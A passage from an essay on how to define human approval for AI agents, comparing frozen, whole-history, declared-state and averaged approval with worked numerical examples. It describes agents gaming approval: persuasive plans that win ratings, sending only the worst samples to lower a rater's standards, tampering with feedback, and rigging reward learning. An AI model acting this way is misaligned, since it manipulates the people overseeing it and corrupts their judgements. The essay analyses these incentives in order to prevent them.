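A persuasive plan is more dangerous. Freezing Hugh stops the agent from preparing him before he reads *x*, but the text of *x* can still manipulate him. An agent that searches millions of plans for the highest A₀(*x*) may well find one whose description persuades him to approve. QACI reduces this risk when the user writes a scoring formula from their own notes, because they don't have to read the system's proposals.

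### Predictions that nobody can check

Suppose Hugh actually rates only one plan on Tuesday and gives it a 6. One model of Hugh treats him as a fixed evaluator with an impression of 6. Another treats him as an anchored rater with an impression of 4 whose last rating was 8, which also gives a 6. If both models assign another plan an impression of 2, the first predicts that Hugh would have rated it 2 in *s*₀, and the second predicts 5. Asking Hugh about that plan afterwards doesn't show which prediction is right, because he is no longer in *s*₀.

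Researchers could test both models on Hugh's answers at thousands of other moments. The results would be good evidence about how he works in general, and they might be enough to rule out one of the models. But these tests would never directly check the ratings that make up the definition, and their results would be least reliable for questions unlike any he had answered.

A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* doubted that an AI system could work out what Christiano's definition implied. In the commenter's example, the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the person's brain data, a short code from which nobody could feasibly recover the original. People who knew where the data came from could still be fairly sure that the resulting goal would forbid torture, but the system couldn't derive this from the definition. Christiano's essay had suggested that the system could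 use people's understanding of one another, or simply ask them. The commenter replied that using this understanding would first require a usable model of a person, which the system might not have the computing power to build. The commenter also didn't see how asking would work while nobody can define torture formally.

Critics of QACI also questioned whether "what the user would have answered" has a definite meaning. Leake replied that the mathematics might pick out the wrong thing but would not be under-defined. The formula does produce a result from whichever pairs of programs fit, but Leake's reply doesn't show that this result is what Hugh would have said.

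### Whether later learning should count

Hugh cared little about privacy in January and a great deal by December. If the chosen moment is in January, the agent keeps exposing people's data in December despite his objections. Leake accepts that QACI locks in the user's values and considers this desirable. One argument for locking them in is that the agent might have caused the December objections, or prevented stronger ones. A definition that followed Hugh's current views would give the agent a motive to shape them.

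A less rigid defence is to ask the January Hugh how the agent should treat his later views. He may well answer, "Ask me then." Leake makes a similar point about QACI, whose users could choose a goal that leads the system to build an assistant that asks people what they want. But the January Hugh would have to explain how to tell learning from manipulation, which is hard to do (see Section 1). If his instructions are poor, the agent again has an incentive to change the later Hugh.

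Philosophers have debated the similar question of whether a person's earlier states have any authority over the present one. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) argues that earlier states have no authority of their own and matter only through what they leave in the person's present mind. It also argues that people should treat their beliefs about what they thought at other times like their beliefs about what other people think.

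One of Hedden's examples is Frank, a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while physicists who disagree at a conference do not. Hedden argues that this is because the physicists have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. On his view, physicists who shared all their evidence would also be irrational if they disagreed.

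Another example is a machine that destroys a traveller in New York and creates identical copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original person. Hedden points out that we can work out, without settling that dispute, what each copy should believe from its present evidence. The hypothetical users of QACI are in much the same position, since they share a past up to *s*₀ and then read different files.

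If Hedden is right, Hugh in December owes his January self no more deference than he owes a colleague who knew the same things. So despite the shared term, time-slice rationality doesn't support the time-slice definition, which lets a person's judgement at one moment overrule all their later judgements. However, Hedden's article covers only belief, and approving of an action is partly a matter of preference.

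Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, objects that some requirements of rationality govern processes that take time, such as reasoning. On his view, a change of mind that comes from good reasoning differs from the same change caused by lightning striking the person's head. He thinks Hedden's mistake about rationality is similar to concluding, in Zeno's paradox, that an arrow never moves because it doesn't move at any single instant.

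Hugh's December view deserves more weight if he reached it by thinking about data leaks than if the agent wore him down, and we can't tell which happened by looking at him at either moment alone. Hedden replied that Podgorski's cases were unconvincing, but allowed that there might be requirements on reasoning, as long as they derive from more basic requirements on a person at a single moment.

Plans provide a different reason to give weight to a person's earlier states. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement of rationality extends over time, namely the requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of a university degree, which takes years of stable commitment. If Hugh approved a three-year building project in January, the agent has some reason to continue it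 in December, even if Hugh wouldn't start it then. But Hugh still decides in December how to complete the plan, which the frozen definition doesn't let him do.

### Reward models and preference data that age

Developers already use a frozen evaluator when they train language models on human preferences. They often collect comparisons from many raters, fit a reward model that predicts them, and then use its scores to train the language model. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. For a request *q* and two answers, *a* and *b*, the probability that a rater prefers *a* is

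P(*a* over *b*) = σ(*r*(*q*, *a*) − *r*(*q*, *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The reward *r* has no input for the rater, the date or the earlier items. Once training has fixed the model's weights, scoring many answers doesn't change how it scores the next one, and anyone with access can check what score it would give another answer. That avoids the problem of unanswerable counterfactuals, but the model doesn't represent any one person at one moment, because it is trained on labels that many people supplied over months. If they saw items in random orders, their order effects are averaged into the scores, but if they all saw the same order, the model can learn the resulting bias as if it were a preference.

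Fitting a model to the data also averages over changes during the collection period. Suppose raters compare a blunt answer with a polite one in twelve equal monthly batches. In each of the first six months, 80% prefer the blunt answer, and in each of the last six, 40% do. A model that gives every batch equal weight predicts 60%, which was not the true share in any month.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose giving older comparisons less weight. They let the reward depend on time and estimate its value at the present step, T. A comparison from step *t* gets the weight

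γ^(T − *t* − 1),

where γ is between 0 and 1. They apply these weights to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the example, the latest batch has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, and the oldest γ¹¹. The last column of the table converts the weights into the number of equally weighted batches that would give the same precision, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*².

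| γ | Estimated share preferring the blunt answer | Equivalent number of batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 60% | 12 |
| 0.8 | 48% | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 3.0 |

Stronger discounting brings the estimate closer to the current 40% but uses less of the data. If preferences hadn't changed, stronger discounting would only have made the estimate noisier. Other options from research on related learning problems include using only the most recent data or restarting the estimate from time to time.

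Son and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed methods that ignore time when preferences drifted, and matched standard training when they didn't. But they simulated the drift, for example by labelling data with one reward model and then switching to another, suddenly or gradually. The experiments show that discounting can handle such changes, but they don't measure how fast real raters' preferences change.

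Discounting by date also favors newer labels whatever caused the change. Labels that shifted because the raters were replaced, the workforce was tired or the public had already been influenced by AI systems would all count as the latest preferences. Carryover within a session stays in the data, because labels from the same session get almost the same weight. The trained model is frozen at step T, so, as Son and colleagues acknowledge, future users will deal with a model aligned to past preferences.

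## Defining approval over whole histories

The alternative to fixing Hugh at one moment is to let his approval change as he does. Approval of *x* after history *h*, written A(*h*, *x*) in Section 2, is then whatever Hugh would answer after living through *h*.

Defining approval over whole histories describes Hugh as he actually is. When he rates a plan on Thursday afternoon, his rating is his approval of that plan given his history up to then. Under the frozen definition, it would only be evidence of what he would have said on some earlier morning. Ratings he doesn't give remain hypothetical, but they start from a real history, and nobody has to reset him. He can also correct himself if he learns in October that an abbreviation refers to a dangerous dose, and plans that use it lose his approval from then on.

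### What past ratings can't show

No long history happens twice, so a prediction of Hugh's next rating has to rely on past histories that somebody considers similar. Suppose he once gave a plan a 4 after three harsh ratings, and gave a nearly identical plan a 7 after a good night's sleep. Today he has slept well and has just given three harsh ratings. A model that matches histories by recent ratings predicts 4, and one that matches them by sleep predicts 7. More data would help only slowly, because ten yes-or-no features distinguish 1,024 kinds of history, and even 5,000 past ratings would average only about five per kind.

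Ratings given after different histories also have no common scale. Suppose plan A would leave Hugh in a state where he rates its results 8, and plan B would leave him in a state where he rates its results 6. If the first state makes him rate everything 3 points higher, plan B may have done better. Having him rate the same test item in both states wouldn't settle which plan did better, because a difference between the two ratings could mean that he uses the numbers more loosely in one state or that he has really changed his mind about the item.

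### Steering in two steps

A system that chooses what Hugh sees also chooses the state he is in when he judges it. Suppose he asks an agent for examples of other systems' reports to learn what to expect. The agent can send a fair sample or only the worst reports it can find. Hugh rates the examples from 0 to 10, then rates the agent's own report, which is the same in both cases.

| First action | Rating of the sample | Rating of the agent's report | Total |
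|---|---|---|---|
| Send a fair sample | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Send only the worst | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Hugh rates the selective sample 2 points lower because it looks thin, but it also lowers his standards, so he rates the report 4 points higher. If his standards stay low for *n* reports, the agent gains 4*n* − 2 points by misleading him. Every number in the table is Hugh's real approval after a real history, so there are no grounds under the definition for correcting the total. If Hugh would have given the report a 5 before he saw any sample, the frozen definition gives the honest sample a higher total than the selective one, 13 to 11.

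Christiano's approval-directed agent would also send the fair sample, because it chooses each action by that action's rating alone, and 8 is higher than 6. The problem in this example comes from adding ratings over time. But judging one action at a time isn't a complete defence, since the agent could put the worst examples and its own report into a single message.

Training can bring the problem back even if each action counts separately, because Hugh often rates an action after it has affected him. Uesato and colleagues address this by having the agent draw two actions independently from its current policy, carry out one, and ask Hugh about the other. If the action carried out makes Hugh generous, the extra points go to whichever action he was asked about, so training doesn't favour the one that made him generous. In a simulated 3D environment where agents could tamper with their feedback,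 ordinary training methods produced tampering and this method didn't, although a program rather than a person supplied the approval.

As noted in Section 2, this works only if the tampering raises all ratings equally. If the selective sample raises the ratings of careless reports by 4 points and careful ones by 1, training will favour carelessness.

### Rewards that a system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a general model of this problem, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts: the possible states of the outside world, *s*; the person's possible cognitive states, θ; the system's actions, *a*; a rule for how both kinds of state change,

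T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*);

and a reward function R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for each θ. The cognitive state θ includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions, so it corresponds to the evaluator's state in Section 2. Each R_θ also covers events that happen while the person is in some other state. A person can therefore object now to something they would welcome after being manipulated.

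In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to normal. In his normal state, Bob rates doing nothing 10 and showing him the theories −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates showing him the theories 100 and doing nothing −100. Over three steps, a system that adds up his ratings as he gives them can get a total of 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 by doing nothing each time, or −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by showing him the theories each time.

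Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best according to every state Bob could reach, so somebody has to decide which states' ratings count. The researchers compare eight ways of deciding, partly by applying them to two further examples. In one, Derek longs to be a poet but will dislike the life once he has it. In the other, readers of a news feed enjoy clickbait at first and then lose trust in the feed.

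| Objective | Whose ratings count | What it permits or blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Permits converting Bob |
| Final | The person at the end | Permits converting Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Blocks later changes of mind, but still makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Blocks improvements the system could bring about, but still makes Derek a poet |
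| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Blocks all influence, including wanted influence |
| Myopic | The person now, about the next step only | Permits clickbait and prevents useful long-term planning |
| Privileged | The person in one state that somebody selects as correct | Depends on the selection, and can still move the person out of that state |
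| Unambiguously desirable | Every reachable state, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Blocks any change that one state rejects, so often permits only inaction |

The frozen definition resembles the initial objective, and Derek's example shows a limit to the protection it offers. A system that serves his initial ambition has no incentive to win over the later Derek, but it changes him anyway by helping him become a poet. It then keeps encouraging him while he rates his life −10 at every step.

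Letting Bob rate his conversion −1,000 to show how much it horrified him would not fix real-time ratings, because the converted Bob could raise his own numbers in reply. Carroll and colleagues point out that this bidding would never end. Adding the ratings also only makes sense if the two Bobs share a scale, and that assumption failed for plans A and B.

The researchers' strongest argument applies the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but disapprove of converting Bob, yet a rule based only on ratings and how they change must treat the two cases alike. Distinguishing them would require more information, such as whether the system had deceived the person, and the researchers doubt that designers could include every relevant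 fact.

Recording the full history does not solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove that any of these objectives can become an ordinary decision problem if the description of the world includes everything that has happened so far, but their proof assumes that someone has already chosen the objective.

These examples are invented, and every reward and the way it changes are known in advance. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. To learn the rewards in practice, the researchers suggest pooling data from many people. This requires another assumption about which histories are similar, namely that different people can be in the same cognitive state and change by the same rules. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which of a friend's wishes count.

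In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose governing how a system changes people's preferences instead of choosing one set of preferences to satisfy. They want people to endorse those changes on reflection, and they want limits on manipulation. But after his conversion, Bob may well endorse it on reflection, so someone still has to decide whether to count his reflection from before the conversion or after it.

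### When a learner can't steer what it learns

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when a system that learns its goal while pursuing it can steer the learning towards an easier goal. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor depending on what a parent says. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1, so the child would do better if the parent said "banker".

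A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal depends only on facts about the environment, and the learner's history merely provides evidence about those facts. If μ stands for a possible environment and R for a reward function,

P(R | *h*) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | *h*), summed over environments μ.

The child's case satisfies this if both parents are sure to agree, because asking either one only reveals a fact that was already settled.

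A weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*, meaning the learner's behaviour can't change the reward function it learns on average. If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, then the average is an equal mix of the two careers' reward functions whichever parent the child asks. The process is then unriggable, but the child still influences it, because when the parents disagree, its choice of parent decides the career.

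If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. It would accept a penalty of 1 for asking its mother, since 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1, even though the penalty is a pure loss under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of waste under some relabelling of its reward functions.

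An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals without swapping the sides. Each goal still has a 50% chance after a swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

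The researchers also trained simulated agents on a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents always said "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. Because it asked neither parent, it was left with an even mixture of the two goals, which gave it an apparent score of 4.9. Its score was −0.1 by the goal the parents would have given it, compared with 0.9 for going straight to the stethoscope.

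Whole-history approval is riggable in the two-step example, because the agent can expect its report to get a 5 or a 9 depending on which sample it sends. Three instructions about an envelope, adapted from Armstrong and colleagues, show how the definitions differ:

- "Maximise the reward that somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago" resembles the frozen definition.
- "Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour" resembles the whole-history definition, and the agent can write the reward itself.
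- "Maximise the reward that would have been in this envelope in an hour if we had not turned you on" removes the incentive to write it.

Armstrong and colleagues show that the last method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In Hugh's case, the method uses the ratings he would have come to give without the system, much as the natural-shifts objective does. He then can't benefit from anything the system teaches him. They concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. The main attraction of whole-history approval is that Hugh can change his mind at any time, which means he can modify the process while it runs.

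### A person still learning what they like

Ignoring history can be a mistake even if the person's preferences never change. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who repeatedly requests one of several options without knowing at first how rewarding each one is. A robot sees the person's requests but not their rewards, and decides which option they get. One of the paper's examples is someone trying different ways of arranging a desk.

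Suppose a familiar arrangement is always worth 0.5 to Hugh, while a new one is worth 1 on 70% of days and 0 on the rest. He tries the new one on a bad day and goes back to the old one. A robot that treats him as a noisy fixed evaluator takes his repeated requests as evidence that he prefers the old arrangement and keeps supplying it, so neither learns that the new one is worth 0.2 more per day on average. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot which always supplies the most requested option can get stuck this way forever.

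They also simulated people who used five different learning strategies. For three of the strategies, a robot that assumed the person already knew what they liked had a worse estimate of the true rewards after watching five choices than before watching any. They then had robots assist these simulated people for 50 rounds, with four options that each gave a reward of 0 or 1. When the robot had the correct model of how the person learned, assistance increased the total reward for four of the five strategies, by between 0.60 and 3.75. The fifth strategy was already close to the best possible. When the robot ignored learning, assistance reduced the total for four of the five, by as much as 3.95.

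No real people took part, and a robot with the wrong model of learning also did harm in many cases. But the result shows why a system might need Hugh's history even if its only goal is to find his stable preferences. In a version where the robot could act before the person, it learned to try the options on the person's behalf, then watch their choices, then settle on the best option. A strict ban on influencing the person would rule out the first step, and the later steps depend on it.

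### Putting the state in writing

A compromise between freezing Hugh and following his whole history is to write down which parts of the past are allowed to affect his judgements. He reads the same document, *d*, before every judgement, and approval becomes A(*d*, *x*). The document might be a guideline, a set of precedents or a summary of the case.

A guideline records general lessons, such as "reject any report that cites an invented source". Precedents show what a 4 or an 8 looks like, which helps keep the scale steady. A case summary preserves the context Hugh needs to judge the fifth step of a plan. All three make changes of standard visible, because somebody has to edit the text. They omit whatever nobody wrote down, including skills Hugh can't put into words.

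But leaving something out of the document doesn't remove it from Hugh. He reads the guideline while still tired, or still under the influence of the last report. The declared state is sufficient only if his earlier history makes no further difference:

P(R | *d*, *h*, *x*) = P(R | *d*, *x*) for every history *h*.

To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to rate either a batch of poor reports or a batch of good ones. Everyone would then read the same guideline and rate the same 20 test reports. With the spreads from Section 7 (1.5 points between people and 1 point of noise), 115 people per group would give a standard error of √(2 × (1.5² + 1²/20)/115) = 0.2 points for the difference between the groups' averages.

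A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the guideline suffices. The researchers should decide beforehand what difference they can tolerate, say half a point, and check that the whole 95% interval (about 0.4 points either side of the estimate) lies within that limit. They should also compare the groups report by report, since one batch might raise the ratings of careless reports and lower those of careful ones without changing the average. The test in Section 2 requires later ratings to match too, so the comparison should follow people through a series of judgements.

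Random batches are also too easy as a test if an agent will choose what Hugh sees. A guideline might cancel the effect of ordinary poor reports but not of the one report in a million that an agent finds by searching. Researchers would need to do their own search for histories that contain such reports. Someone other than the agent also has to choose the precedents and write the case summaries, because an agent that picks ten precedents from a thousand has as much control over what Hugh sees as the one that picked the worst reports.

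Constitutional AI comes close to using a declared state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this method derives critiques and preferences from a written set of principles, then uses them to guide the training of an AI system. An AI evaluator can start every comparison afresh, but it may interpret the principles differently from Hugh. Researchers could test this by having both judge the same items.

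### Renewing approval at set times

Another compromise is to freeze Hugh's standards and update them on fixed dates. This keeps what he has learned by each date but leaves out anything he learns afterwards until the next update. If his rating of some action falls by 0.1 points a month, a standard updated once a year is up to 1.2 points out of date, and one updated every six months is up to 0.6. Developers do something similar when they collect new preferences and retrain a reward model.

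An agent has a reason to influence Hugh's next standard if its reward depends on what happens after the renewal, but not otherwise. Renewal also may not undo earlier influence. Carroll and colleagues note that a converted Bob, asked again, may repeat that he wants more conspiracy theories.

Hugh could rate a fixed set of items every month to show whether his views move too far between renewals. Before each renewal, researchers could also run the randomised comparison from Section 5 to find out whether using the system had shifted people's standards.

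### Averaging over histories

The history-averaged approval of Section 7 is a third compromise. In the two-step example, suppose the designers give equal weight to the fair sample and the selective one. The agent's report then gets (5 + 9)/2 = 7 whichever sample the agent sends. The ratings of the samples themselves don't change, so sending the fair sample earns a total of 8 + 7 = 15 and sending the selective one earns 6 + 7 = 13.

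Averaging over histories protects the standard only if the designers fix the distribution independently of the agent. If they estimate it from the histories people actually have, an agent that sends selective samples to enough people will raise the average. Averaging also makes the ratings of different items comparable, but it drops what Hugh has learned about the present case unless every history in the distribution includes it.

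Designers can test whether the stated distribution is adequate by varying it. The report scores 5.8 if the selective sample gets a fifth of the weight and 8.2 if it gets four-fifths. An agent that acts only on ratings of 7 or more would withhold the report in the first case and submit it in the second. If reasonable distributions lead to different decisions like this, the decision depends at least as much on the designers' choice of weights as on Hugh.
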